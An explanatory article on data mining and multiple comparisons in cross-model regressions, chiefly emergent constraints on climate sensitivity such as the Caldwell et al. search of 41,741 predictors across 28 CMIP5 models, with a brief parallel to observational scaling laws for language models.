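# Data mining and multiple comparisons in regressions across climate models and language models

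## Predicting climate sensitivity from correlations across models

In a cross-model regression, each data point is one model. Climate scientists use these regressions to narrow their estimates of future warming. They look for a feature of today's climate that correlates, across climate models, with how much each model warms, and then they measure that feature in the real climate. But only a few dozen climate models exist, and each produces thousands of quantities that a researcher could try, so some will correlate with warming by chance. In this field, data mining means searching through many such quantities for the ones that correlate best with warming. Statisticians call the resulting risk of chance correlations the multiple comparisons problem.

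### Climate models and why they disagree

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere, ocean and land into a grid of cells and uses the equations of physics to calculate how conditions in each cell change over time. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a recent model uses about four million cells for the atmosphere alone. These cells are still too large to resolve how clouds form, so modellers use parameterisations, which are approximate formulas that estimate the combined effect of small-scale processes from the quantities the grid does resolve. There is usually more than one defensible formula, and different groups choose different ones.

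The usual measure for comparing the results is equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual global warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide, in kelvin (one kelvin of warming equals one degree Celsius). Running a full model until its climate settles takes thousands of simulated years, so most groups estimate ECS from a shorter run. They quadruple the carbon dioxide at once, run the model for 150 years, plot the planet's energy imbalance against the warming so far, fit a line, extend it to zero imbalance, and halve the warming at that point.

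The models' runs come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world carry out the same experiments and pool the output. The relevant rounds of the project here are CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that ECS ran from 2.1 to 4.7 K across the CMIP5 models and from 1.8 to 5.6 K across the CMIP6 models, so the newer models disagree more. Most of the spread comes from clouds, and in particular from how much less (or more) sunlight low clouds reflect in each model as the planet warms.

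Weather forecasters can settle disagreements of this kind by checking predictions against enough hurricanes to see which parameterisations work better. Nobody can do that for the climate of 2100, and the historical record helps less than one might expect. *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability* (Cox, Huntingford and Williamson, 2018) compared 16 CMIP5 models with observed temperatures since 1880 and found that models with high and low ECS both reproduced the warming reasonably well. Models with a high ECS respond more slowly, and the models also differ in how much heat their oceans take up and in the radiative forcing from greenhouse gases and other influences. These differences can offset one another over the past century and still lead to very different amounts of future warming.

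### From a line through the models to an estimate for the Earth

A cross-model regression is a way around this. Call the quantity to be predicted the target, y, and call any observable quantity that might correlate with it a candidate predictor, x. Every model supplies one value of each. The researcher plots one point per model and fits a straight line:

y = b₀ + b₁x + error

Here b₀ is the intercept, b₁ is the slope, and the error is a given model's distance from the line. The line is fitted using only data from the models. The researcher then takes a real observation of x and reads the corresponding y off the line. The result is an emergent constraint, a relation across models between an observable and a future climate response that researchers combine with a real observation to narrow their estimate of that response. It is called "emergent" because each model gives only one point, so the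 relation appears only when many models are plotted together.

In the classic case, warming melts snow and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and adds to the warming. The same thing happens every spring on a smaller scale. Hall and Qu showed in 2006 that models with a strong springtime effect also have a strong effect under long-term climate change, and the relation has since held in three rounds of CMIP. Satellite measurements of the springtime effect can therefore show which models have it about right. It helps a great deal that both variables measure nearly the same process. ECS combines many processes, so it is much less obvious which variable should be used to predict it.

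### A worked example: temperature variability

Cox and colleagues proposed a measure of how much global temperature fluctuates from year to year. They called it Ψ (psi):

Ψ = σ / √(−ln α)

σ is the standard deviation of yearly global temperature around its trend, and α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next year's. Ψ is large when temperature wanders far from its trend and takes a long time to come back.

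Cox and colleagues had a physical reason to expect a link between Ψ and ECS. They treated the planet as a single store of heat disturbed by random weather, with λ as the extra heat it sheds to space for each degree it warms. If λ is small, random disturbances change the temperature more and the recovery is slower, so Ψ is large. A small λ also means more warming from carbon dioxide, because ECS equals the heating from doubled carbon dioxide divided by λ. The equations for this simple planet make ECS proportional to Ψ. Cox and colleagues estimated the constant of proportionality from the climate models' average heating and noise, which gave a predicted slope of 12.2. They then fitted a slope of 12.1 across 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre.

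Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, refitted the same data and obtained an intercept of 1.23 and a slope of 12.06. The observed value of Ψ is 0.13. The estimate for the Earth is therefore

ECS = 1.23 + 12.06 × 0.13 ≈ 2.80 K

The uncertainty comes mainly from two sources. Models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.59 K, and the observed Ψ has a standard error of 0.016, which is about 0.19 K of ECS when multiplied by the slope. The square root of the sum of the squares of 0.59 K and 0.19 K is about 0.62 K. For a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the middle 66% runs from roughly 2.2 to 3.4 K. The full calculation, which also includes uncertainty in the line's position, gives practically the same interval.

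That would be a large gain in knowledge. For decades the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had put the likely range of ECS at 1.5 to 4.5 K, and the new interval was about 60% narrower. In its 2021 report, the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4 K, with a best estimate of 3 K.

The 2.2 to 3.4 K interval comes from treating the real Earth as one more model, scattered around the same line as the rest. Williamson and Sansom think this is indefensible as it stands, because a process missing from every model could shift the real relation without showing up in the plot. They calculated how the interval widens as confidence in the physical argument falls. For someone who thinks the relation is only "likely" to hold in reality, which they take as 66% confidence, the interval becomes 1.8 to 3.8 K, with little change in the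 central estimate.

Critics also objected to the measure itself. In a published reply, *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, they argued that the result depends on which models are included in the fit, and that Ψ mostly reflects the response to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, when it should reflect natural variability. As Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024) recount in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, Cox and colleagues conceded that their method of removing the trend leaves some of that response in the data. But they argued that an influence common to all the models helps, because the more sensitive models respond to it more strongly and so fall into the right order. The fit also departs from the simple theory, in which ECS is strictly proportional to Ψ and the line therefore passes through the origin. The slope agrees impressively with the theory,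 but the intercept is 1.23 with a standard error of 0.46, which is some way from zero.

Even in this theory-led case, Cox and colleagues had to choose the length of the time window over which to remove the trend, which affects Ψ. They computed the constraint for windows of roughly 45 to 70 years and chose 55, where the interval was narrowest and the fitted slope was closest to the theory. The best estimate changed little across the range, so I doubt the choice matters much here.

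A bigger concern is that other constraints on the same quantity give different answers. Williamson and Sansom ran several of them through the same procedure. One that uses the mixing of air in the lower atmosphere as its predictor gave a 66% interval of 3.6 to 5.0 K, which does not overlap with 2.2 to 3.4 K. Each interval is based on a clear correlation across CMIP5 models.

### Significance, and what happens to it after a hundred tests

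The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for. In the original fit of ECS against Ψ, r was 0.77, so the line accounted for about 59% of the variation in ECS among the 16 models.

Sixteen points can show a correlation even when nothing connects the two quantities. The null hypothesis is the assumption that this is the case: the true correlation is zero, and whatever the sample shows is luck. The p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one in the data. Schlund and colleagues compute it by way of the quantity

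t = r√(M − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where M is the number of models. Statisticians know how t behaves when the null hypothesis is true, so they can look up how often chance alone would produce a value that large. With r = 0.77 and M = 16, t is about 4.5 and p is about 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000. Schlund and colleagues used a larger set of CMIP5 models, found a weaker correlation, and got p = 0.0032, about one in 300. Both figures are probably too small, since the formula takes the models to be independent and many of them share code.

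Researchers set a significance threshold in advance, commonly 0.05 (the "5% level"), and call a result significant if its p-value falls below it. The p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the relation were an accident. Because the calculation assumes an accident, p = 0.05 does not mean there is a 5% chance that the relation is one, though people often read it that way.

The calculation also assumes a single test, on a predictor that the researcher picked without looking at how well it correlates. Suppose instead that a researcher tests 100 predictors at the 5% level, and none has any real connection to ECS. On average, five will pass. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99%. The best of the hundred will typically have a p-value of 0.01 or lower. A reader who sees only that result cannot tell it from a single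 test of a predictor chosen in advance. The more tests someone runs, the more will pass a fixed threshold by chance, which is called the multiple comparisons problem.

In their 2020 review, Williamson and colleagues wrote, loosely by their own account, that if a search finds many constraints at the 90% confidence level, roughly one in ten will be invalid. The real share could be far higher, because one in ten is the fraction of worthless candidates that pass at that level. If someone tests 1,000 candidates and all are worthless, about 100 will pass, and every one of those will be invalid. How many of the passing constraints are valid depends on how many good candidates were tested, which nobody knows beforehand.

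Climate research is unusually exposed to data mining because it has few models and many variables to search. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, put the typical sample at 10 to 60 CMIP models, while the archives hold a vast number of variables, each of which can be averaged over any region, season or height. Caldwell and colleagues used a computer to test 41,741 candidate predictors. A large search can also be spread across many research groups, if each tests a few ideas and publishes the ones that work, and then no single paper shows how large the search was. But Nowack and Watson-Parris also point out that the parts of the climate system are so tightly coupled that some of the relations found by a blind search will have a real mechanism behind them. Rejecting every relation found by a search would lose those as well.

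What does a strong correlation show when it was the best of many tried? Researchers now use the same design for language models, the AI systems that produce text. They treat each existing model as one data point and fit a line, known as an observational scaling law, that predicts a model's performance on some other task from its scores on standard tests. They have many such tests to choose from, and the models, like climate models, often share developers, data and code.

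## How strong a correlation chance produces when many candidates are tried

With 28 climate models, the best of 100 unrelated candidate predictors typically correlates with the target at about 0.48. The best of 41,741, the number Caldwell and colleagues tested, typically reaches about 0.71. Calculating such figures requires only the number of models, the number of candidates, and the standard test for a single correlation.

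### One unrelated predictor

Take one candidate that has nothing to do with the target. Its correlation across M models will still differ from zero, because a few dozen points almost never balance exactly. If the models are independent and the target is normally distributed, the probability of each value of r is proportional to

(1 − r²)^((M − 4)/2)

*Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) states the same result in terms of r², which follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (M − 2)/2. The exponent on 1 − r² in the density of r is (M − 4)/2, so it grows with the number of models. With 10 models the exponent is 3, and a correlation near 0.5 is about 42% as likely as one near zero. With 28 models the exponent is 12 and a correlation near 0.5 is 3% as likely. With 100 models the exponent is 48 and it is about one-millionth as likely.

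The p-value, calculated from t as in the previous section, is the probability that an unrelated predictor correlates at least as strongly as a given r, in either direction. For r = 0.5 and 10 models, t is 1.63 and p is 0.14, or about one unrelated predictor in seven. For 28 models, t is 2.94 and p is 0.0067, or one in 150. For 100 models, p is about one in 8 million.

### The best of many

If a researcher tries K candidates, all unrelated to the target, the expected number that exceed a given r is K × p. With 28 models and r = 0.5, that is 0.7 candidates out of 100, about 11 out of 1,700, and about 280 out of 41,741. These averages hold even if the candidates resemble one another, but the number of false positives then tends to vary more between searches, with many in one and none in the next.

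The largest chance correlation is typically around the r at which K × p equals 1, meaning that p is 1/K. The best of K independent candidates will exceed this r about 63% of the time. For a single candidate the rule gives r = 0, so the first column of the table shows the usual 5% threshold for one test instead.

| Models (M) | One candidate, 5% threshold | Best of 100 | Best of 1,700 | Best of 41,741 |
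| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 28 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 43 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

A correlation of 0.7 across 28 models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing K. If the researcher chose the predictor in advance, chance would produce a correlation that strong about once in 29,000 tries. If the researcher picked the best of 41,741 candidates, chance would produce an average of 1.4 correlations that strong per search. The best correlation also varies fairly little from search to search. With 28 models and 41,741 independent candidates, it would be above 0.72 in half of all searches and between 0.68 and 0.78 in nine out of ten.

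Across 16 models, the correlation between ECS and Ψ was 0.77. The best of about 2,000 unrelated candidates would typically correlate with ECS as strongly by chance. This doesn't count against the result of Cox and colleagues, because they derived Ψ from a theory and did not search through 2,000 candidates. But the correlation is only as convincing as the account of where Ψ came from.

*Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) explains the pattern in the table geometrically. Subtracting the average from a variable's M values and scaling the result to length one gives an arrow in a space of M − 1 dimensions. The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so searching K candidates for the highest correlation means finding the arrow closest to the target's. In a space of few dimensions, even a modest number of arrows leaves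 no large gaps, so one of them points close to the target's direction. With M fixed, the highest correlation produced by chance approaches 1 as K grows.

Zhang also derives a simple approximation for the largest chance correlation:

√(1 − K^(−2/(M − 2)))

For 28 models and 41,741 candidates, this gives 0.75, a little above the 0.71 in the table, and the gap is larger for smaller searches. The formula is still useful for showing how K and M trade off. The result depends on (log K)/(M − 2), so squaring the number of candidates raises the chance correlation about as much as halving the number of models. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 takes only computer time, but nobody can easily double the number of climate models to compensate.

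Real candidates are not independent. Cloud cover in one region resembles cloud cover in the next, so 41,741 such quantities provide far fewer than 41,741 separate chances of a high correlation. Zhang's formula is still a valid upper limit however the candidates are related, so the overlap can only lower the best correlation that chance produces. Related models raise it, because they amount to fewer data points.

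### Searching all pairs, or searching for one target

Williamson and Sansom illustrated the problem by generating 430,000 random numbers and arranging them as 43 imaginary climate models with 10,000 unrelated outputs each. They reported that the largest correlation between any two outputs usually falls between 0.7 and 0.85, well above what researchers accept as an emergent constraint.

The arithmetic supports the lower part of that range. Ten thousand outputs form about 50 million pairs, and about one pair in 50 million should have an r above 0.74. The largest r should fall between 0.72 and 0.78 in nine runs out of ten and reach 0.85 in only about one run in 30,000, so the top of the range looks too high for independent normal numbers.

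More importantly, most searches for a constraint on ECS involve far fewer comparisons than this experiment. Williamson and Sansom let any output pair with any other, which gives 50 million comparisons. A researcher who wants to predict ECS has already fixed one side of the pair, which leaves 10,000. With 43 models, the best of those will typically correlate with ECS at about 0.56 by chance. That correlation still looks respectable, and in a single test it would have a p-value of about one in 10,000. But it is much weaker than 0.74, so anyone who judges constraints on ECS against the 0.7 to 0.85 range will dismiss too many of them.

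The all-pairs figure applies when the researcher can also choose the target, for example by looking for any future change in any region that some present-day quantity predicts. Many searches fall between a fixed target and a free choice of target. Someone who tries 10,000 predictors against five versions of the target makes 50,000 comparisons, though the effective number is somewhat lower because the versions resemble one another.

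Williamson and colleagues ran a smaller all-pairs experiment. Each imaginary model produced 100 random numbers, which form 4,950 pairs, and they plotted the distribution of the correlations for several numbers of models, including 5 and 30. The formulas above imply that with 5 models, about 10% of the pairs, or roughly 500, have a correlation stronger than 0.8, and the strongest reaches about 0.997. With 30 models, no pair should have a correlation stronger than 0.8, about 24 have one stronger than 0.5, and the strongest reaches about 0.63.

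Williamson and colleagues point out that adding variables creates more pairs, so the number of strongly correlated pairs grows while their fraction stays the same. They also call their example extreme and unrealistic, because a climate model is not a random number generator and many of its outputs are physically linked. The experiment shows how much correlation to expect without those links.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

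The candidates in these experiments are worthless, but screening also exaggerates the correlations of good ones. An observed correlation depends partly on the true relation and partly on which models happen to exist. A search for the highest correlation favours candidates with both a strong true relation and good luck, so the winner's observed correlation is nearly always higher than its true one.

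Suppose 100 candidates each have a true correlation of 0.4 with the target, and their sampling errors are largely independent. In a sample of 28 models, the best candidate will show a correlation of about 0.7. It would appear to account for about half of the variation in the target, when it really accounts for 16%. In a fresh set of models, its correlation would be 0.4 on average.

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, measured this kind of inflation in a regression with several predictors. They simulated 1,000 sets of 40 observations in which one predictor had a weak real effect, with a slope of 0.05, and seven others had none. They applied stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their p-values, with a lenient threshold of 0.15. When the procedure kept the real predictor, its estimated slope averaged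 0.168, more than three times the true value.

With 40 observations, a slope has to be at least about 0.23 in either direction to reach p = 0.15. An accurate estimate would have been too small to pass, so the procedure selected the predictor only when the estimate greatly exaggerated its effect. The average is below 0.23 because in some runs the estimate passed with the wrong sign.

An exaggerated correlation leads directly to an interval that is too narrow. The models' spread around the fitted line is approximately

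spread around the line = original spread × √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.7, √(1 − r²) is 0.71, so the fit seems to remove 29% of the uncertainty. If the correlation is due to chance, the fit has removed none. With 10 models and 41,741 candidates, the strongest chance correlation is typically 0.95, and the apparent reduction is about 69%.

An accidental correlation also shifts the estimate. Suppose the models' values of ECS average 3 K with a standard deviation of 0.8 K. Without any constraint, the middle 66% of that distribution runs from about 2.2 to 3.8 K. Suppose also that a predictor has an accidental correlation of 0.7 with ECS, and that the real observation lies one standard deviation above the models' average. The regression line then gives a best estimate of 3.56 K for the Earth, and the 66% interval becomes roughly 3.0 to 4.1 K. If a second accidental predictor has the same correlation but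 a real observation one standard deviation below average, its interval is roughly 1.9 to 3.0 K. Two worthless constraints with clear correlations can therefore produce intervals that hardly overlap. Published constraints on ECS disagree in much the same way. Accidental correlations would be enough to produce this disagreement, although there are other possible reasons for it, such as processes missing from the models.

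Williamson and Sansom do not think widening the intervals with their method can make a data-mined constraint reliable. Even at their lowest confidence level, the fitted line still sets the centre of the interval. They advise against using the method at all in such cases.

### Freedman's paradox

Researchers often keep several predictors from a search and fit them together. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how misleading this can be. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, treated one column as the target, and used the other 50 as predictors. He fitted a regression on all 50, kept those with p-values below 0.25, and fitted a second regression on them using the same data. The second regression falsely appeared to show that the predictors were related to the target. Statisticians now call this Freedman's paradox.

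Freedman ran the simulation only ten times, but he also derived what to expect in large samples. The blogger Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times. R² is the share of the target's variation that the whole regression accounts for. The F statistic compares that share with what the same number of unrelated predictors would produce, and a value near 1 means the share is no larger than that.

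| Average over 1,000 runs | All 50 predictors | Only those with p < 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the whole regression | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) reports another 1,000 runs of the same design, with an R² of about 0.5 before screening and 0.37 after it.

The R² of 0.50 in the first regression is unsurprising. On average, k unrelated predictors account for a share k/(M − 1) of the variation among M data points, which is about half for 50 predictors and 100 points. The F test takes this into account, and its average p-value of 0.50 is what we should expect when the predictors are unrelated to the outcome. In the second regression, R² is lower, but it comes from only about 12 or 13 predictors. The p-value falls from 0.50 to 0.011 because the F test leaves out the 37 or so predictors that were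 tried and dropped.

The same formula shows that R² quickly becomes uninformative as predictors are added to a cross-model regression. With 28 models, ten unrelated predictors would account for 37% of the variation on average, and 27 would fit any target perfectly. A climate researcher with thousands of candidates could not run Freedman's first regression and has to screen the candidates one at a time, which is a far more severe screening than his.

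Screening also makes confidence intervals unreliable. In a version of the experiment with 40 data points and 20 unrelated predictors, Lukacs and colleagues screened at a lenient threshold of 0.15 and found that 95% intervals for the selected slopes contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. They note that with a threshold of 0.05 the figure would be 0%. A predictor passes at that threshold only if its 95% interval excludes zero, so the interval for any unrelated predictor that passes must be wrong.

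*Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) makes the same point about researchers who test individual predictors only after the whole regression has passed an F test. With only one predictor, the two tests are identical, so every unrelated predictor that passes the first also passes the second, and the false positive rate among the reported results is 100%.

A fair test compares the final fit with the best fit that the same search could have found in noise. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) applies this test to a gene study in which a procedure chose 25 measurements out of 47,292, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. The test compares that 0.92 with the highest correlation that any 25 of the 47,292 measurements could reach with random noise.

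Climate scientists have long known about this problem. *Strategies for assessing skill and significance of screening regression models* (Lanzante, 1984) reviewed how to separate true skill from artificial skill, the apparent accuracy that screening creates, by running the same screening procedure on random data. Its new results applied only to predictors that are independent of one another, and the outputs of a climate model seldom are.

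## The test of 41,741 candidate predictors in 28 climate models

Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, correlated 41,741 features of the present climate with ECS across 28 CMIP5 models to see whether there were more strong correlations than chance would produce. Their first test suggested there were, but the excess disappeared once they accounted for similarities among the models.

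### An earlier search of 1,700 radiation measures

In 2011, Huber, Mahlstein and colleagues searched the patterns of sunlight and heat radiation in the CMIP3 models for predictors of ECS (*Constraints on climate sensitivity from radiation patterns in climate models*). Caldwell and colleagues counted 1,700 combinations of measures and regions in this search, drawn from 28 radiation variables. Several correlated highly with ECS, including the effect of clouds on the heat radiation that reaches the ground and the sunlight that arrives under clear skies. Combined with satellite measurements, these relations gave a best estimate of 3.3 K for ECS and a likely range of 2.7 to 4.0 K.

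Huber and colleagues repeated the estimate with seven other observational datasets and got best estimates between 3.3 and 3.6 K. This suggests that the estimate depends little on the choice of observations. But it is little evidence about whether the correlations were accidental, because all eight estimates rely on the same relations across the same models.

Huber, Knutti and colleagues (2009) presented an early version of the work at a conference under the same title. They based their estimate of 3.7 K on measures whose correlation with ECS was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Across 24 independent models, about 22 of 1,700 measures unrelated to ECS would pass that threshold by chance. Caldwell and colleagues remark that the earlier team struggled to establish the significance of its results, and they devoted their own paper entirely to that problem.

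### Field significance

Climate scientists already had a method for judging many tests at once, which Livezey and Chen introduced in 1983 for maps, where a researcher runs the same test at every location. For example, they correlated the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of the El Niño cycle, with the height of a pressure surface in the atmosphere at many locations over 29 years. As Ventura, Paciorek and Risbey explain in *Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses*, the researcher counts the locations with significant results and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce at least that many. If that probability is below 5%, the map has field significance, meaning that it contains more significant results than chance would plausibly produce.

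If a researcher tests 100 independent locations on a map at the 5% level, nine or more will pass by chance about 6% of the time, and ten or more about 3% of the time. The map as a whole is therefore significant at the 5% level only if at least ten locations pass.

Real locations are not independent. If one passes by luck, its neighbours probably will too, so large counts occur by chance more often than this calculation implies. Researchers can account for this by simulating random data in which neighbours are as correlated as in the real data, or by replacing the number of locations in the calculation with a smaller, effective number.

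Field significance applies only to the collection of tests as a whole. In an example that Ventura and colleagues discuss, researchers tested for trends in a measure of winter storms at 3,024 locations in the Northern Hemisphere. Trends at 941 locations were significant at the 5% level, compared with 151 expected by chance. The map was field significant, with p below 0.001, but the method did not identify which of the 941 trends were real.

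### The first test

Caldwell and colleagues built their candidate predictors from 48 variables in each of the 28 models. For each variable, they calculated the average, the year-to-year variability and the size of the seasonal cycle over a range of latitude bands, seasons and heights in the atmosphere. This produced 41,741 candidates, about 870 per variable.

The first test had four steps:

1. Correlate every candidate with ECS across the 28 models, and count the correlations stronger than 0.7 in either direction.
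2. Replace the 28 values of ECS with 28 independent random numbers, leave the candidates unchanged, and count again.
3. Repeat the second step 1,000 times, and find the 95th percentile of the random counts.
4. Compare the real count with that percentile.

They randomised ECS and left the candidates unchanged because many candidates are near copies of one another. Random candidates would lack these resemblances, and it would be hard to construct artificial ones that reproduced them all.

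When candidates resemble one another, the average number of strong chance correlations stays the same, here about 1.4, but the number varies more from one random run to the next. If all the candidates were independent, the 95th percentile would be 4. If they instead formed 3,000 groups of 14 identical copies, the average would still be about 1.4, but roughly nine runs in ten would have no strong correlations and most of the others would have 14, so the 95th percentile would be 14. Caldwell and colleagues kept the real candidates in every random run, which automatically accounted for their resemblance.

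The real count was above the 95th percentile. Taken at face value, this meant that some of the strongest correlations reflected physical relations between today's climate and ECS.

### What related models do to the comparison

Some climate models are related because they share code. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, describe one CMIP5 model, FIO-ESM, that uses the same atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code as another, CCSM4, and adds a treatment of ocean waves. More than a quarter of the 36 models they studied use some version of the same atmosphere code. Related models tend to have similar climates and similar values of ECS.

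In an extreme case, an archive might contain 14 independent models, each entered twice under different names. Every correlation across the 28 entries would equal the correlation across the 14 distinct models. Strong correlations arise by chance much more often with 14 points than with 28, so even if no candidate were related to ECS, about 220 of the 41,741 would have a correlation stronger than 0.7.

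In the first test, the two copies of a model would receive different random numbers in place of ECS. The random runs would therefore behave as if there were 28 independent models, and average 1.4 strong correlations. The researcher would compare 220 with 1.4 and conclude that many of the candidates were real predictors, when none were.

The archive that Caldwell and colleagues used had the same problem in a milder form. Similarity between models raised the number of strong correlations with the real ECS, but it could not raise the number in the random runs, because the random targets had no family resemblances. The average number that chance produces depends steeply on how many independent models there are:

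| Independent models | Chance that an unrelated candidate exceeds 0.7 | Expected number out of 41,741 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 1 in 29,600 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 1 in 7,100 | 6 |
| 22 | 1 in 3,500 | 12 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,700 | 25 |
| 14 | 1 in 190 | 220 |

These figures come from the previous section's formula for a single unrelated predictor, which assumes a normally distributed target. Caldwell and colleagues drew their random numbers from a uniform distribution, but this should make little difference as long as the candidates' values are roughly normal.

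### Removing candidates and removing models

Caldwell and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which kind of resemblance was responsible for the excess.

They first reduced the number of candidates by repeatedly finding the two most closely correlated and deleting one of them at random, until the desired number remained. The number of strong correlations fell steadily because there were fewer candidates. The counts from the random runs also fell, and the conclusion about significance stayed the same, as we should expect if the random runs already reproduced the correlations among candidates.

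The experiment also showed that the raw count of strong correlations is arbitrary, because it depends partly on how many versions of the same quantity the archive contains. If ECS followed tropical air temperature, the count would be huge, because so many other tropical quantities follow that temperature too. The count would be small if ECS followed the flow of heat from the surface near the North Pole, which few other quantities resemble.

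Next they did the same with models, each time deleting one model from the most similar pair, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. If the models were independent, each deletion should make strong correlations more common. The random counts rose from the first deletion, but the real count barely changed until they had removed at least four models, so the first few must have contributed almost no new information.

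The last experiment removed the eight most similar models, leaving 20, and then built the number back up by adding randomly chosen duplicates of the remaining models. The number of strong correlations with the real ECS stayed the same. In the random runs, each added model received a new random number, and the count kept falling. A researcher could therefore make almost any search look significant under the first test by adding enough duplicates.

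Caldwell and colleagues estimated that the archive contained about 24 independent models, based on the point at which the real count began to change. They then compared the real count with random runs for 24 models. The real count was now about level with the random counts, close to their 95th percentile. Lowering the number of models by only four, from 28 to 24, had reduced the apparent excess over chance to a borderline result.

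The estimate of 24 is rough. Elsewhere, the paper describes the count as practically unchanged down to 22 models. An estimate of 22 would raise the expected number of chance correlations from 6 to 12.

### The effective number of models

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, directly estimated how many independent models would carry the same information as 24 related CMIP3 models. This is called the effective number of models. They mapped each model's errors in simulating 35 features of the observed climate, such as rainfall and cloudiness, and removed the part of each map that resembled the average error map across all the models. They then calculated how strongly the remaining errors correlated between each pair of models.

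One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of these correlations. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the models' variation lies along one independent pattern. The effective number is

M_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If no two models are correlated, every eigenvalue is 1 and M_eff equals M. If all the models are identical, one eigenvalue equals M, the rest are zero, and M_eff is 1. If two of three models are identical and the third is uncorrelated with them, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0, and M_eff is 9/5, or 1.8. This is below 2 because the duplicated model has twice the weight of the other.

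Pennell and Reichler took this formula from *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999), which deals with the matching problem for maps: how many independent regions a weather pattern contains. An equivalent version makes it easier to see what drives the result:

M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1) × average r²)

where the average is over all pairs of models. Modest correlations add up quickly, because there are so many pairs. With 24 models, a typical correlation of about 0.3 between pairs is enough to reduce the effective number to 7.5.

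That was Pennell and Reichler's estimate by this method, and their other method gave 9. Models from the same institution were not the main reason the effective number was low. When Pennell and Reichler removed six models that had a close relative in the archive, the effective number was less than 10% higher than they would expect for an archive of that size.

The estimates also ranged from about 3 to about 15 depending on the climate feature. Features with smooth, large-scale error patterns gave low numbers, and features with noisy patterns gave high ones. Part of this difference may come from chance rather than shared ancestry, which would make the figure of 7.5 too low. A smooth map contains only a few independent regions, so two unrelated smooth maps can easily correlate at 0.3 by chance, and the formula doesn't distinguish such correlations from those caused by shared ancestry.

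Sanderson and colleagues used a different method for 36 CMIP5 models, representing each model's climate as a point in an abstract space where similar models lie close together. They treated two models as near duplicates if the distance between them was less than a chosen radius. A model with no close neighbours counts as one, and each of two identical models counts as a half. The total was 22.5 with a smaller radius and 15.5 with a larger one. Removing the first ten models, chosen for being redundant or inaccurate, hardly changed the total for the larger radius.

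There is evidently no single correct count of independent models. Caldwell and colleagues kept 24 of the 28 (86%), but the later totals imply closer to half. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein, 2017), cited related work by Sanderson's group as showing that a quarter to a half of the CMIP5 models the group analysed were functionally redundant. If that applied to the 28 models in the 2014 search, 14 to 21 would be left, and the expected number of strong chance correlations would be between about 17 and 220.

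### The corrected test

A good test would therefore not rely on any one estimate. Caldwell and colleagues replaced the 28 related models with artificial "meta-models" constructed to be unrelated to one another. Each meta-model is a weighted combination of the original models, with weights given by an eigenvector of the models' correlation matrix.

Suppose, for example, that two models, A and B, are similar and vary by the same amount. Their sum and difference are then uncorrelated, so a researcher can use them as data points in place of A and B. The more alike the models are, the smaller their difference becomes. If they are identical, the difference is zero and the researcher can drop it, leaving one data point for what was really one model. With 28 models, the eigenvectors give uncorrelated combinations that account for all the relationships at once, and the researcher drops the combinations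 that vary least.

Caldwell and colleagues used the same weights to calculate each meta-model's ECS and its value for each of the 41,741 candidates. They again counted the correlations stronger than 0.7 and compared the count with those from 1,000 runs in which random numbers replaced the meta-models' ECS values. Independent random numbers were an appropriate comparison this time because the meta-models were also independent. They repeated the procedure for every reasonable number of meta-models, so they did not have to decide how many independent models the archive contained.

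The real count of strong correlations was below the 95th percentile of the random counts for every assumed number of independent models, so there was no significant excess.

The correction makes the results harder to interpret. A climate scientist who sees an outlier in an ordinary scatter plot can identify the model and investigate its clouds, but a meta-model mixes many models, some with negative weights, and has no physics of its own. Sanderson and colleagues make a similar point and propose deleting the most closely related models as a less formal alternative.

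### Real predictors that a count would miss

Caldwell and colleagues conclude that none of the 41,741 candidates predicts ECS better than chance could reasonably explain. This conclusion is well supported for the collection as a whole, but the test works by counting, so it provides very little information about any individual candidate.

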